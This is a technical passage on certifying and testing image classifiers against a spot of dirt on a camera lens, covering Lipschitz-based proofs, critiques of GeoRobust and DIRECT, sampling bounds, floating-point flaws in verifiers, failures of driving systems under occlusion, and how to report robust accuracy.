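The proof can need far fewer runs when the margin varies. A box with half-width $h$ and margin $c$ at its centre is safe if $c>Lh$, so boxes with large margins can stay large. Suppose there are four parameters, $L=20$, and a program cuts each unproved box into thirds along every parameter, giving 81 smaller boxes. A box a third of the range wide is safe if the margin at its centre is above 3.33. The threshold falls to 1.11 for a box a ninth wide and 0.37 for one a twenty-seventh wide. If only one box needs further division at each stage,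 the proof takes 241 runs instead of 194,481.

Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, determined how many tests such a procedure needs. Their algorithm always divides the box with the most extreme value still possible, and after each test it gives a proven limit on how far the best value found can be from the true optimum. In terms of the margin, the number of tests needed to bring this limit down to $\varepsilon$ is nearly proportional to

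$$\int_\Theta\frac{d\theta}{\big(m(x,\theta)-m^*(x)+\varepsilon\big)^d}.$$

Regions where the margin is close to its minimum dominate this integral. Bachoc and colleagues also proved that no algorithm that certifies its result can do much better, even if it knows the function in advance, as long as $L$ is larger than the true steepest slope. Their proof makes the dip argument quantitative. With fewer tests, a cone of height $8\varepsilon$ with sides no steeper than $L$ would fit in an untested region.

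Proving that a result is the worst case can take far more tests than finding it. For a constant function, a single test finds the minimum, but certifying it takes about $(L/\varepsilon)^d$ tests. Similarly, if a classifier's margin is small but nearly constant over the whole range, its worst case is easy to find but takes many tests to certify.

### Estimated and proven limits

The certificate is valid only if $L$ is at least as large as the true constant. The steepest slope measured between any two tests is a lower bound on that constant, which may be much larger. *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) notes that observations give such a lower bound and that a useful upper bound may be unobtainable.

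Estimating the slope limit from the tests alone can make a classifier look safe when it isn't. In the small network from the opacity example, the margin is 1 at opacity 0, 0.4 at 0.35 and 0.6 at 0.7, so the steepest slope between neighbouring tests is 1.71. With that as the limit, the margin between 0.35 and 0.7 could not fall below 0.2, but the slope actually reaches 4 and the margin drops to −0.2. With the correct limit of 4, the same three tests give a lower bound of exactly −0.2.

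Statistics does not turn the measured slope into an upper limit. For noisy simulations, Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, states that an upper bound is impossible to estimate unless every point has been sampled, because the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope over the whole range. The data do support a lower confidence bound, which approaches the true constant as the number of test points grows. Keslin suggests lowering the confidence level so that this bound overshoots the constant more often. That may give a better guess, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any particular chance of overshooting after a given number of tests.

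*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) also takes the largest slope in the data, after allowing for noise, and uses a theorem from learning theory to argue that this estimate is close to the true value with high probability. The theorem limits how often new data would exceed the estimated slope but not by how much, so it does not rule out a narrow dip, where the slope exceeds the estimate rarely but by a large amount.

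Some optimisation methods multiply the steepest observed slope by a safety factor. Jones and Martins point out that too large a factor slows the search, while too small a factor can make it miss the optimum. Doubling the slope would have prevented the false certificate in the opacity example, but whatever factor is chosen in advance, a narrow enough dip would still produce a false certificate.

A proven limit has to come from the formula for the spot and the weights of the network. The spot's part is easy to calculate. In the smoothing example, the soft black spot changes the picture by a distance of about 1.1 for each pixel it moves. For the network, multiplying the maximum stretch factors of all the layers gives a valid but usually very loose limit. If each of 20 layers can at most double a distance, the product is about a million, even if the whole network never stretches any distance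 more than tenfold. Calculating the exact constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, as Froese and colleagues note.

The certifiable networks in the tutorial by Brau and colleagues avoid this problem because their design keeps the constant small, but the grid can still be large. Suppose the margin changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between pictures, and the spot may be anywhere in a 224 by 224 pixel picture. In scaled units, $L$ is then about 348 for the two coordinates of the centre. If the lowest margin is 0.5, the grid needs 349 points per coordinate, or about 122,000 runs, even with the radius and opacity fixed.

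Sometimes no finite constant exists. For example, if a sharp-edged disc moves continuously but the program makes each pixel either fully opaque or fully transparent, the pixel values jump, and the margin can jump too. The evaluator then has to change the model or bound the size of the jumps separately.

### GeoRobust's "verified" accuracy

GeoRobust counts an image as "verified" if its estimate of a lower bound on the margin is positive. The estimate is

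$$\hat m-\hat K s,$$

where $\hat K$ is the steepest slope measured so far between the centre of a box and the new test points around it, and $s$ is half the sum of the side lengths of the box with the lowest margin.

This is a true lower bound if $\hat K$ is at least as large as the real slope in that box and the box contains the worst case. Wang and colleagues state the second condition, but the algorithm checks neither. On the opacity example, the lowest margin after the first division is 0.133, in the interval from 0.467 to 0.7, and the steepest measured slope is 2.57. The resulting estimate is −0.167, which is above the true minimum of −0.2 and so is not a lower bound.

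Wang and colleagues observed that the estimate kept changing after the lowest margin had settled, because the search went on finding steeper slopes. Each time, the previous estimate had used too small a constant. The estimate also depends on units, because it applies the steepest slope along any parameter to the box's width in all of them. Measuring the angle in radians instead of degrees can therefore change which images count as verified. The formula uses only the best box, so dividing that box further raises the estimate towards the lowest margin found, without any new test elsewhere in the range.

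Their convergence theorem does depend on the true constant $L$. With $n$ parameters, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum takes up to about $(L/\varepsilon)^n$ iterations. Their ImageNet benchmark used four parameters and allowed 150 iterations. If $L$ were 20, the theorem would guarantee only a result within 5.7 of the minimum, and getting within 0.5 would take up to 2.56 million iterations. They prove that the geometric transformations have a finite constant but leave the constants of particular networks outside their scope, so the theorem gives no numerical guarantee for any classifier they tested.

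The evidence that GeoRobust searches well comes from comparing it with grid search. In five tests with a single parameter, it verified exactly the share of images that survived a grid search with 2,000 points, using 244 runs on average. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, both figures were 74.8 per cent. The grid points were about a hundredth of a degree apart, so any failure that both methods missed would have to span an extremely narrow range of angles. With four parameters, a grid of 100,000 points has only about 18 values per parameter if it divides them evenly. Neighbouring angles would then be more than 2 degrees apart, so agreement between the two methods is much weaker evidence that no failure was missed.

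Even perfect agreement with a grid does not prove the result, because both methods can miss the same dip. Wang and colleagues nevertheless list GeoRobust's 74.8 per cent beside 70.6 per cent for TSS and conclude that GeoRobust performs better. The TSS figure is the share of images with a certificate at a stated confidence, whereas the GeoRobust figure is the share with a positive estimate. An evaluator should treat the images that GeoRobust labels verified as unresolved.

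### Two guarantees claimed for a landing system

Theau and Ducoffe, who applied GeoRobust to the runway detector, go further and state that the boxes DIRECT selects for division at each iteration necessarily contain the worst case. We can test this claim on a margin that depends on one parameter, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The margin is 0.9 up to one sixth, except for a dip to −0.5 between 0.10 and 0.12. It then falls linearly to 0.5 at one half, rises linearly to 0.8 at five sixths, and stays level after that.

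| Interval | Margin at the centre | Lowest margin inside |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 to 0.333 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 0.333 to 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.667 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The three intervals have the same width, so DIRECT selects only the middle one, which has the lowest margin at its centre, but the worst case is in the first. The function satisfies the usual assumption, with a finite Lipschitz constant of 140, but the claim is still false. GeoRobust can select several boxes of the same size, but selecting two would add only the last interval. GeoRobust's estimated lower bound at this stage is 0.3, so it would call the image verified.

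A box that DIRECT selects does not necessarily contain the optimum. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) describes the selection rule as choosing boxes that could contain the optimum if the constant had a certain value. Jones and Martins give an example using the Shubert function, a standard test problem with 18 equally low global minima. Of the first 415 tests made by a version of DIRECT without a minimum-improvement rule, 255 were around a local minimum that was not a global one. A global minimum lay nearby, in a larger box that the algorithm had not selected because the value at its centre was poor.

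DIRECT eventually finds the dip in the example, once it has cut the intervals around it down to 1/243 of the range. Convergence in the limit means that, for every continuous function, the result is close enough after some number of iterations, but nobody can work out that number without a bound on the slope. *Global Search Based on Efficient Diagonal Partitions* (2011) names this as a practical weakness of DIRECT, which works with a whole set of possible bounds and so has no meaningful rule for stopping at a desired accuracy. GeoRobust also stops dividing boxes below a set size, so even with unlimited time it would search only a very fine grid.

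The error matters for Theau and Ducoffe's proposed next step, which is to pass the selected boxes to an exact verifier. They report that these boxes shrink to less than 20 per cent of the range within ten iterations. A proof for them would leave the rest of the range unproved. DIRECT has not shown the remaining boxes to be safe and may return to them later. The verifier therefore has to cover the whole range, though the search can be used to choose which boxes to check first.

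They also claim a "guaranteed robustness zone" for the roll angle. For each range of distances to the runway, they looked for the smallest roll limit, up to 45 degrees, at which an attack caused failures on more than 90 per cent of the images. The zone is the area where attacks reach 45 degrees without passing that threshold. An attack could therefore succeed on 89 per cent of the images and the system would still be in the zone.

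Their own results also contradict the label. For most distances, the gradient search reached 45 degrees without meeting the criterion, which would put the system in the guaranteed zone. On the same system, GeoRobust met the criterion at about 15 degrees for the closest approaches and about 30 degrees for longer distances. The gradient search had missed these smaller angles, and a better search than GeoRobust might find even smaller ones.

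Theau and Ducoffe give conditions under which the position error has a finite Lipschitz constant. The network must keep selecting the same detected runway over the whole range, the corner positions must change at a limited rate, and the corners must never form an arrangement that makes the position calculation unstable. They do not calculate the constant or check the conditions for each image. When the network loses the runway, the error jumps to the penalty of 5,000 metres, so no finite constant exists.

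None of this affects the study's comparison of search methods or the failures it found. Each failure is a specific roll angle, with or without a contrast change, at which the system exceeds the error limit or loses the runway. At distances under 2,600 metres, allowing roll of up to about 15 degrees either way was enough to cause such a failure on at least nine images in ten.

### Bounding the share of failures

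Random sampling supports a weaker statement that needs no limit on the slope. If $N$ independent draws from a fixed distribution produce no failure, the chance $(1-q)^N\le e^{-qN}$ of missing a failing share $q$ gives a limit on that share. With confidence $1-\delta$,

$$q\;\le\;\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

For 3,000 draws and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 0.1 per cent. It does not depend on the number of parameters, so it is the same for eight spots as for one. It also holds when the margin jumps, as in the landing system.

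A search that finds no failure can still miss a small failing region. A region 1 per cent wide in each of three parameters fills one millionth of the range, so 3,000 uniform draws have a 0.3 per cent chance of hitting it. A 95 per cent chance would take about three million draws, or 300 million with four parameters. The margin does not have to dip implausibly sharply for such a region to exist. With $L=20$, if the margin falls to −0.1 in the interior of the range, the guarantee that it stays at or below zero covers only 1 per cent of each parameter's range.

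The draws must be independent, so the points that DIRECT or an evolutionary search chose do not count towards $N$. The 95 per cent confidence applies to each image separately, so about 50 of the bounds for 1,000 images could be false. To have 95 per cent confidence in all 1,000 bounds at once, the evaluator can divide the 5 per cent error rate equally among them, which raises the number of draws per image from 3,000 to about 9,900.

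The bound on the share of failures applies to the distribution that produced the draws. If the draws were uniform but dirt on the road is more common in some positions than others, the bound does not apply directly. But if no kind of spot is more than ten times as likely on the road as in the test, the probability of failure on the road is at most ten times the bound of 0.1 per cent, or 1 per cent.

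Methods for rare events concentrate the draws where failures seem more likely. Importance sampling draws more spots from those parts of the range, such as where the spot overlaps the sign, and gives each of these spots a smaller weight to correct for the oversampling. Multilevel splitting works in rounds. The program draws 1,000 random spots, keeps the 100 with the lowest margins, and creates 900 new ones by repeatedly making small random changes to those it kept, rejecting any change that takes the margin back above the cut-off. Each round narrows the search to about a tenth of the previous region. Six selections reach a millionth of the range, and at ten changes per new spot this takes about 46,000 runs instead of millions.

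Splitting works only if the margin falls gradually towards the failure. In the example with three intervals, the margin around the dip is 0.9, higher than almost anywhere else, so the first round would discard that area unless a draw landed in the dip. A splitting run that finds no failure therefore gives an estimate that failures are rare, without the guarantee that plain sampling gives.

A partial proof can make the bound much tighter. Suppose a verifier has certified 99 per cent of the parameter range and run out of time on the rest. If 3,000 random draws from the remaining 1 per cent produce no failure, then with 95 per cent confidence, failing parameter values make up at most 0.1 per cent of that part and 0.001 per cent of the whole range.

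A bound on the share of disturbances that cause a failure is enough when the specification allows a stated failure rate, the disturbance arises by chance rather than from an attacker, and the test distribution is realistic or its error has a known limit. Camera vibration can meet these conditions. For a spot that stays on the lens, the allowed rate has to be per car rather than per frame. Plain sampling is also too slow to confirm very low rates. Showing that at most one spot in a billion causes a failure takes three billion draws without an error, or 87 days of computing per image at 400 runs per second.

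## What a proof about images leaves open in a deployed system

Suppose an evaluator has certified every test image for every spot in the range. Each certificate is a theorem about one image and a network that calculates with exact numbers. The network in the car rounds its calculations, receives images outside the test set, and passes its outputs to software that steers and brakes. The car can therefore fail even if every certificate is true and the spot equation matches real dirt perfectly.

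### Networks that round

In the common 32-bit floating-point format, the numbers just above $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) are 2 apart. Adding 1 to $2^{24}$ therefore gives $2^{24}$ again, and then subtracting $2^{24}$ leaves 0. In the 64-bit format, the same calculation gives the exact answer, 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this difference to build an attack. They gave a classifier of handwritten digits an extra unit that computes the sum, connected so that a result of 0 makes the network give wrong answers. The classifier was right on 98.11 per cent of the test digits in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. A verifier that bounds the exact result gets 1 for the sum, so its proof covers only the harmless behaviour and does not hold for a 32-bit copy in a car.

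Rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added, and that order varies with the hardware, the software library and even the number of images in a batch. One network classified 98.11 per cent of digits correctly when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but only 0.11 per cent when the same processor and library handled one image at a time.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed a planted failure triggered by a different numerical precision and the best hidden of three failures that depend on the order of operations. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already produced counterexamples to the proofs of two verifiers.

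An attacker has to plant failures like these. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined whether ordinary training produces them too. Three normally trained image classifiers had false certificates, but only for changes of total size between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. The usual tests allow changes of 0.14 to 0.3, and at that size a search found no false certificate for any test image. In 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared for changes of up to 0.009, so rounding deserves more attention on chips that use low precision to save power.

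Murray then altered the digit classifier's weights to add a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, but 32-bit numbers near a million lie about 0.06 apart, so rounding errors obscure the useful signal. The altered classifier was still 98.33 per cent accurate. The certifier, which assumes exact arithmetic, still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but a search found counterexamples for 24 of them. The same change to a CIFAR-10 classifier produced 370 false certificates.

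Murray's remedy is to bound the rounding errors separately. If rounding can move the margin by at most $D$ anywhere in the range, a certificate still holds if the margin proved in exact arithmetic is greater than $D$. The grid certificate in the previous section left a margin of 0.024. Rounding affects both the tested and the untested margins there, so the certificate holds if $D$ is 0.011 or less. This condition will probably hold easily for a network trained by the evaluator's own team. It needs checking for weights from an outside supplier, and the precision, library and batch size in the car should match those in the analysis.

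### One hundred certified images

A certificate for a photograph of a stop sign covers that photograph under every spot in the range, but not the next frame of the same video, taken a metre closer, because the clean image is different. Generalizing from tested images to new ones is therefore statistical, even when the proofs are rigorous.

Suppose the evaluator draws 100 images at random from those the camera will capture, and the method certifies the correct label for all 100. We can then be 95 per cent confident that it would do the same for at least 97 per cent of new images, by the bound for random draws without a failure. If it certified only 99 of the 100, the 97 per cent would fall to about 95 per cent.

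Up to 30,000 of a million new images could therefore lack a certificate. Some of these would be unresolved and others would have a real counterexample. To lower the limit to one image in 10,000, the evaluator would have to certify every one of about 30,000 images. At 28 minutes per image, the time Balunović and colleagues needed for their largest network, this would take one computer 583 days.

The calculation assumes that the images are independent, but frames from the same drive are not. Suppose the 100 images come from five drives, and the 20 images from each drive are so alike that they all pass or all fail. The sample then contains only five independent cases, and up to 45 per cent of drives could still fail. The calculation is also invalid if the evaluator chose the classifier because it did well on these 100 images.

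The most important extra assumption is that the test images resemble those met in use. If 20 per cent of the driving takes place at night and all the test images show daylight, the 3 per cent limit applies only to daytime driving. For all driving, the limit is $0.8\times3+20=22.4$ per cent, because the tests don't rule out failure on every night image. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about research on certificates, which relies on a few benchmark collections such as MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They argue that the collections' lack of diversity limits how far the results transfer.

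### Certified and wrong

Cullen and colleagues mainly argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate gives the distance to the nearest image that the classifier labels differently, and that other label may be the correct one. If an attacker has already altered the image, the certificate can guarantee that small corrections will not change the attacker's chosen label.

Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and outputs the same class with probability 0.75. With pixel noise of standard deviation 0.5, the smoothing formula gives it a certified radius of 0.34 on every image, although its accuracy is poor.

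They add that attackers can choose a kind of change that the certificate does not measure. For example, a certified radius of 0.99 on a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels covers a uniform brightening of at most 0.0026, which is less than one grey level. Certificates can even help an attacker who has access to them, by showing where no adversarial image exists. Cullen and colleagues therefore argue that users can reliably act only on a missing certificate, and that the word "guarantee" may lead them to neglect other protection.

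They also accept that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement, but expect the false sense of security to outweigh it. For the lens spot, the case for certificates is stronger than their conclusion suggests. As they acknowledge, the argument about wrong labels applies only to images whose true class is unknown. On labelled test images, a certificate with the correct answer rules out every failure in the range, which no number of trials can do. Dirt also can't respond to a certificate by switching to another kind of change, as an attacker could. The argument about wrong labels still holds on the road, where images have no labels.

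### When the right answer is to abstain

No classifier can read a sign hidden by a fully opaque spot, so a classifier should have to name the sign only while it is legible and abstain otherwise.

A sign becomes illegible gradually as the spot over it grows more opaque. Suppose two signs differ only under the spot, by a total distance of 10, and the spot has uniform opacity $a$. The disturbed pictures then differ by $10(1-a)$. Cullen and colleagues describe classifiers with an extra "abstain" class, designed so that two pictures within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other never get two different labels. With $\varepsilon=1$, such a classifier must abstain on or mislabel at least one of the signs once the opacity reaches 0.9.

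Abstention changes the margin that the evaluator has to check. Write $f_\bot$ for the score of the abstain class. Under heavy dirt, the classifier is safe if the correct class or the abstain class beats every wrong class:

$$\max(f_y,f_\bot)-\max_{j\neq y,\bot}f_j>0,$$

with all scores computed on the disturbed image. Under light dirt, the ordinary margin still has to be positive, with abstention counted as a rival. Otherwise a classifier that always abstains would pass.

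A classifier can meet this requirement at both ends of the range and fail in the middle. Suppose that at opacity $a$ the correct class scores $4-10a$, the abstain class $10a-4$ and a wrong class always 1. With a clean lens the correct class wins by 3, and at opacity 0.8 the abstain class wins by 3. Between opacities 0.3 and 0.5 the wrong class wins, because the correct and abstain classes both score below 1. The exact method for opacity can find such gaps if the evaluator also tests every opacity at which the correct class and the abstain class have equal scores.

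When a classifier in a car abstains, the car still has to do something, usually slow down. *Pictura* (2026) gives some evidence that driving software can learn to respond this way when its view is limited. A simulated driver trained only on camera views became cautious at blind corners, whereas one with access to the positions of hidden road users adjusted its speed to them. This evidence may not extend to a dark smear on the lens, which, unlike a blind corner, may look like empty road.

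### When another box wins

Many systems use a detector, which draws boxes around several objects and gives each box a confidence score. In the landing system that Theau and Ducoffe tested, the program keeps the box with the highest score, provided that score is at least 0.25, and calculates the aircraft's position from the runway corners in that box.

Choosing the box with the highest confidence can turn a tiny change in the image into a large change in the calculated position. Suppose the detector gives the runway a confidence of 0.62 and a nearby taxiway 0.60. If a small turn of the camera lowers the runway's score to 0.59, the program switches to the taxiway and the calculated position jumps, although neither box has moved by more than a pixel. A limit on how fast the corners of each box can move does not rule out such a jump. For this reason, Theau and Ducoffe leave image shifts out of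 their framework.

The geometric calculation then magnifies any error in its input. On 1,000 unperturbed images, the median position error was about 70 metres with the true corners and about 201 metres with the detected ones.

An evaluator can rule out the switch by treating boxes like classes. The margin is then the runway's confidence minus the highest confidence of any other box, and the evaluator has to prove that it stays positive over the whole range. A second proof has to show that the runway's confidence stays above 0.25. A bound on the corners leads to a bound on the position only if both proofs succeed and the position calculation is stable for every arrangement of corners within the bound.

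### Dirt over the pedestrian or beside it

A misread sign may have no effect if the car is already slow, but a pedestrian hidden from the camera may be killed. Guo and Song (*Hidden Hazards*, 2026) measured how much the position of a disturbance affects driving. They took 688 recorded street scenes in which a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist was on or near the path ahead. In each scene they covered part of the front camera's picture with a blurred dark disc or with glare, either over the nearest such road user or at the same height on the far side of the picture. The disturbance is equally strong in both positions, so comparing them isolates the effect of hiding the road user.

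The tested model, AutoVLA, uses camera images to plan the car's path for the next five seconds. The table shows the percentage of plans that collide with a road user. With clean images, 16.1 per cent of plans collided.

| Disturbance | Over the road user | On the far side |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dark disc, medium severity | 20.9 | 16.9 |
| Glare, medium severity | 19.9 | 15.7 |

The disc covers about a third of the picture, but it made hardly any difference when placed on the far side. When placed over the road user, it caused collisions in 39 previously safe scenes and prevented them in 6. In 92 per cent of the scenes with a collision only under this disc, the plan covered more distance than the one for the clean picture, by 5.4 metres on average, as if the hidden area were free road.

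The duration of the glare also mattered. AutoVLA uses four frames covering 1.5 seconds. Strong glare over the road user in all four frames raised the collision rate to 20.9 per cent, but glare in the last frame alone left it at 16.6 per cent, because the earlier frames still showed the road user. Dirt on a lens resembles the first case because it persists from frame to frame.

A second model, Qwen-Drive, slowed down when the disc hid the road user. By day, its collision rate rose by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. At night, moving the disc from the far side to the road user raised the rate by 9.0 points. An evaluation using only daytime pictures would have suggested that hiding the road user barely affects this model's collision rate.

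For these figures, Guo and Song checked a single plan per picture against the recorded movements of the other road users, who could not react. They name closed-loop tests, in which each action changes what the camera sees next, as future work. *AETHER* (2026), a simulator with road users that do react, showed that replaying recorded traffic systematically counts collisions against the planner that it did not cause. The 16.1 per cent with clean pictures is therefore not an accident rate. The comparison between the two positions is more trustworthy because the flaw affects both. However, the scenes come from only 80 drives, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the reported statistics suggest.

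Guo and Song also tried a repair that fills the hidden area from the last clean frame, or uses that whole frame if more than a quarter of the picture is affected. On 600 scenes, with a clean frame two seconds old, it lowered the collision rate under the disc from 21.0 to 16.0 per cent. The repair suits a sudden splash better than a lasting spot, because there is no such recent clean frame when dirt has been on the lens for an hour.

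*OnCue* (2026) hides road users from the planner in simulated traffic but does not simulate dirt on the lens. In one set of its tests, a basic planner collided in every run when the pedestrian was hidden and in 22.6 per cent of runs when the pedestrian was visible. The tests are deliberately dangerous, so these rates do not apply to ordinary traffic.

### Closing the loop

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran closed-loop tests on a real car. They altered the live camera pictures while a neural network steered the car at 20 km/h along a street with parked vehicles. They varied the type and severity of the disturbance but not its position relative to a hazard. They had already applied the same disturbances to recorded pictures and measured how much the steering commands changed. The table compares the two tests for some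 of the disturbances, with severity on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Disturbance | Mean squared steering change on recordings | Highest severity the car completed | Failure above that |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 5 | None |
| Splatter | 0.59 | 3 | Steering too erratic to start |
| Overlaid objects | 0.25 | 2 | Steered too sharply |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | 2 | Steered too sharply |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 4 | Collision |

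In this selection, raindrops changed the steering commands most but never stopped the car, while the filter changed them least and caused a collision after 96 per cent of the route. A mean over recordings can hide a few large errors at critical moments, and it does not measure whether the car recovers from an error or drifts further off course. The study included 119 runs on the vehicle, about one for each disturbance and severity, so chance may explain some individual outcomes. The general mismatch between steering changes and driving outcomes is more reliable because it appears across many disturbances.

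The same study also tested a system that finds obstacles with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. Randomly thinning out the laser points removed 26 per cent of the detections on average, yet the car completed the route at every severity, while noise that removed only 4 per cent led to a failure at every severity. During the drives, the system sometimes lost parked vehicles for a few frames and then detected them again. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that even brief missed detections can cause a collision. Repeated gaps can also keep the planner from settling on a stable path, so that the car turns too little in a bend or leaves the road. A camera error can therefore be harmful even if the next frame corrects it.

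A deployed system can also fail when its perception is correct. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested a driving model in 24 simulated scenes, with and without an added hazard. Adding the hazard raised the share of runs with a front collision from about one in four to about four in five. If, as the title indicates, the model perceived the hazard and failed to act on it, a perfect certificate for the perception network would not have prevented these crashes.

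Many collisions have little to do with what the camera saw. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested detectors on 155 simulated routes, with three runs each, and counted a collision as preventable only if braking could have avoided it. This excludes side and rear impacts, as well as collisions in which the need to brake arises less than $v/6+0.4$ seconds before contact, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second (2.7 seconds at 50 km/h). Most collisions on these routes were not preventable by this definition, so improving the detector would hardly change the overall collision rate.

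The software between the network and the wheels can also hide the network's errors. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examined Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop test whose standard controller replaces part of the network's planned steering with steering towards a point on the route. Without this substitution, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. A closed-loop test of a dirty lens therefore has to use the controller that the car will have, because another controller could correct errors caused by the dirt that the car's own would not.

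## Reporting the result

The claim that a classifier is "76 per cent robust to dirt on the lens" may rest on a proof, on a search that found no more failures, or on a calculation that left out the images on which the verifier ran out of time. To let readers tell which, the evaluator has to count each verdict separately and describe the test in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

### One thousand images

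Suppose the evaluator tests 1,000 labelled images against a black spot anywhere in the frame, with any opacity up to 0.5 and any radius up to 40 pixels.

| Verdict | Images |
|---|---:|
| Wrong label through a clean lens | 50 |
| Right through a clean lens, counterexample found | 190 |
| Right through a clean lens, unresolved | 150 |
| Certificate for the correct label | 610 |

The 50 images in the first row count as failures because each has a counterexample at opacity zero. Adding the 190 in the second row gives at least 240 failures. Robust accuracy is therefore 61 per cent if every unresolved image has a counterexample and 76 per cent if none has. The lower figure is the certified accuracy.

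The gap of 15 percentage points comes entirely from the unresolved images, so more computing can narrow it. If another week produces 90 more certificates and 20 more counterexamples, robust accuracy is then known to lie between 70 and 74 per cent.

Leaving out the unresolved images gives 610 of 850, or 72 per cent. This assumes that the excluded images are safe as often as the rest, but images with a small margin are harder to certify and closer to failure. Dividing by the 950 images that the classifier gets right through a clean lens gives 64 per cent. This figure is valid but measures a different quantity, so the report has to name the denominator. DeepG reports its results as shares of correctly classified images, while TSS uses all test images.

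The range from 61 to 76 per cent applies to these 1,000 images. If the evaluator drew them independently and at random, standard binomial limits put robust accuracy on new images from the same source between 58 and 79 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

In standard 24029-2, on formal methods for neural networks, ISO/IEC (2023) distinguish the same three outcomes: a proof, a counterexample and an inconclusive result. With a file that lists the verdict for each image and the parameter values of every counterexample, anyone who has the network can redraw the spots and check the failures.

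### What has to accompany the figures

The table shows what a report on the lens spot might state.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Perturbation | One black spot, soft edge with β = 1, applied to stored pixel values |
| Parameter range | Opacity 0 to 0.5; radius up to 40 pixels, the size a 0.64 mm printed dot produces on this camera; centre anywhere in the frame |
| Image processing | No rounding after the spot; for camera turns, also the interpolation, padding and focal length |
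| Images | 1,000 drawn at random from 1,000 separate drives, after training ended; none discarded |
| Classifier | The original network, with the version of its weights and its numerical precision |
| Verifier | Name and version, tolerance of the pixel bounds, limit of 30 minutes per image |
| Search | 10,000 random spots and 2,000 chosen by DIRECT per image; every failure confirmed on the deployed program |
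| Confidence level | None needed for the certificates, which involve no sampling |
| Unresolved images | 120 timeouts, 30 stopped without a proof |

Durand and colleagues state most of these items for their camera movements. They used 100 images per dataset, the VENUS verifier, black padding, a tolerance of 0.01 on the pixel bounds and at most 5,000 splitting steps. They give the turns in degrees, but they estimated the focal length, choosing it to keep the angles reasonable and similar across datasets. Doubling the focal length would make the same small turn shift the picture about twice as far, so an angle means little without the focal length.

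Cullen and colleagues also want researchers to report the hardware, the computing time and how far the work can run in parallel. They point out that a user learns little from a certified distance of 2 between images, because there may be many other ordinary images within that distance or none. Using millimetres and degrees avoids much of this problem, since an engineer can compare them with a real lens or camera mount.

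If the certificates apply to a smoothed classifier, the search has to test that classifier too. If it tests only the base network, the share of images certified and the share on which the search found no error describe different classifiers, so they cannot be the lower and upper bounds on one robust accuracy. The report should also give both classifiers' accuracy on clean images, because smoothing can lower it considerably.

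### Curves with a lower and an upper line

A figure for all opacities up to 0.5 does not show how the classifier copes with a slightly dirty lens. A curve does. Its horizontal axis gives the upper limit of the opacity range. One line shows the share of images with a certificate for the whole range up to that limit, and a higher line shows the share without a known failure in it. The true robust accuracy lies between the two lines. For the 1,000 images, the values might be:

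| Opacity up to | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Certified (%) | 95 | 92 | 86 | 79 | 70 | 61 |
| No failure found (%) | 95 | 94 | 92 | 88 | 83 | 76 |

If the specification requires a robust accuracy of 80 per cent on these images, the classifier provably meets it when the opacity limit is 0.2 and provably fails it when the limit is 0.5. The test is inconclusive for limits of 0.3 and 0.4.

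Each image contributes two numbers to the curve: the highest limit for which it has a certificate and the lowest opacity at which the search found a failure. An image with a certificate up to 0.22 and a failure at 0.31 counts towards both lines up to 0.22, only the upper line between 0.22 and 0.31, and neither line from 0.31 on.

Neither line can rise as the range grows, because a certificate for one range covers every smaller range, and a failure found in one range also lies in every larger one. If the certified line does rise, the evaluator has probably counted some image as unresolved at 0.3, where the verifier timed out, even though the image is certified for opacities up to 0.4.

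Accuracy at each single opacity, unlike worst-case accuracy over a range starting at 0, can rise as opacity increases. The small network from the opacity example fails between 0.45 and 0.55 but is correct at 0.7, so a curve of single-opacity accuracy would show it recovering. It still counts as a failure for the range from 0 to 0.7.

Published curves often show only one of the two lines. Durand and colleagues, for example, report only certified shares for sideways camera turns, which fall from 76 per cent of digits at 1 degree to none at 10. Without a searched line, a reader cannot tell whether the classifier misclassifies digits within 10 degrees or the proof method merely fails to certify them.

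Comparing classifiers at a single perturbation size can also mislead. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) compared models under changes to individual pixels. Under one measure of distance, 17 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking when the perturbation size differed from the one a standard benchmark uses. The curves of two models can cross, so the model that is better at a small perturbation may be worse at a large one.

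The upper line also depends on how much searching was done. For another measure of distance, Scionis and colleagues compared their combination of searches with AutoAttack, a standard one. Theirs did at least as well on 8 of 13 models when limited to 4,000 passes through the network, and on all 13 when allowed 12,000. They also compared each search with the best result from a pool of searches, but that result is still only an upper estimate of robustness, since a search outside the pool may find more failures.

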